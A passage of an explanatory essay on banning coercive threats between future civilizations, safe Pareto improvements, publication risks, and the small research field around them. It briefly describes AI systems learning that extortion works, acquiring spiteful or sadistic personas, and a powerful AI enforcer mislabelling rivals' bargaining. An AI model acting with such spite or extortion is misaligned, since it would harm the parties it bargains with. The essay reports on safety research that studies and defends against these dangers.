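A ban would be easiest to introduce before settlement, while one authority could still reach everyone. AI systems that all parties had agreed on could enforce it later by travelling with every expedition and stopping anyone from building suffering minds. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system able to reliably prevent harmful threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides.

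One obstacle is that A would lose by accepting the ban. With Clifton's payoffs and a 60 percent chance that B gives in, a threat is worth 2.2 to A on average. B could offer A at least that much to sign, but paying A not to threaten B is very close to what the ban is meant to prevent. A would also have reason to exaggerate how willing it was to make threats.

If A signed anyway, it might break the ban as soon as it became strong enough to defy the enforcer. An enforcer powerful enough to prevent this would be dangerous in other ways. It could label a rival's ordinary bargaining as extortion, especially since the line between threats and trade is hard to draw. Forethought warns that concentrated power could exclude the correct moral views, and that a majority could ban things that only a minority values.

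A ban on creating minds in agony for any reason would avoid the need to judge A's motives, but it would probably face more opposition because it would also rule out painful simulations that A wanted for research.

A civilization that arose elsewhere would never have agreed to either kind of ban, so our descendants could impose one on it only by force. They could still ban threats by their own side. They could also forbid their own leaders to give in to threats, which might make a policy of refusal more believable.

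### What should researchers publish?

Clifton and the Forethought essay warn that research on threats can help threateners as well as targets. Keeping the basic logic of coercion secret would do little to prevent this, because it has been in print since the Cold War and an advanced AI could probably work it out again. Secrecy would matter more for a new way to make commitments unbreakable, since that would help a threatener more.

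Some defenses need publicity, because a threatener won't target a surrogate goal it has never heard of. Public writing can also influence AI systems directly, because developers train models on it. Adding explanations of SPIs to training data relies on this effect, but detailed accounts of successful extortion could teach models that extortion works.

Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on when it is safe to intervene remains unpublished, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The center is also building a benchmark of how well AI models can do research on SPIs. DiGiovanni plans to keep it internal for now, partly because training models to do better on it could advance their general reasoning.

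### Who is working on this?

Very few people work on these measures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* puts the work on SPIs at the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. In February 2026, the center held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make SPIs more likely. Participants stressed that the basic concepts needed more work and that researchers should test models for clearly bad behavior. The center published its agenda in April and scheduled a four-week course for August to attract more researchers. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, only one of its eight summer research fellows was working on SPIs.

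Six of the other fellows were studying the personas, or clusters of personality traits, that language models acquire in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses especially on traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The center sees no specific path to catastrophe as particularly likely, so it looks for findings that would be useful in many scenarios.

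The Cooperative AI Foundation has helped fund the center's unpublished research on whether training AI systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other situations. It also hosted a seminar on SPIs by Nathaniel Sauerberg, one of its fellows. Forethought's 2025 series covers many ways to improve the long-term future, including rules for space, but its essay on trade and compromise has only a short section on threats.
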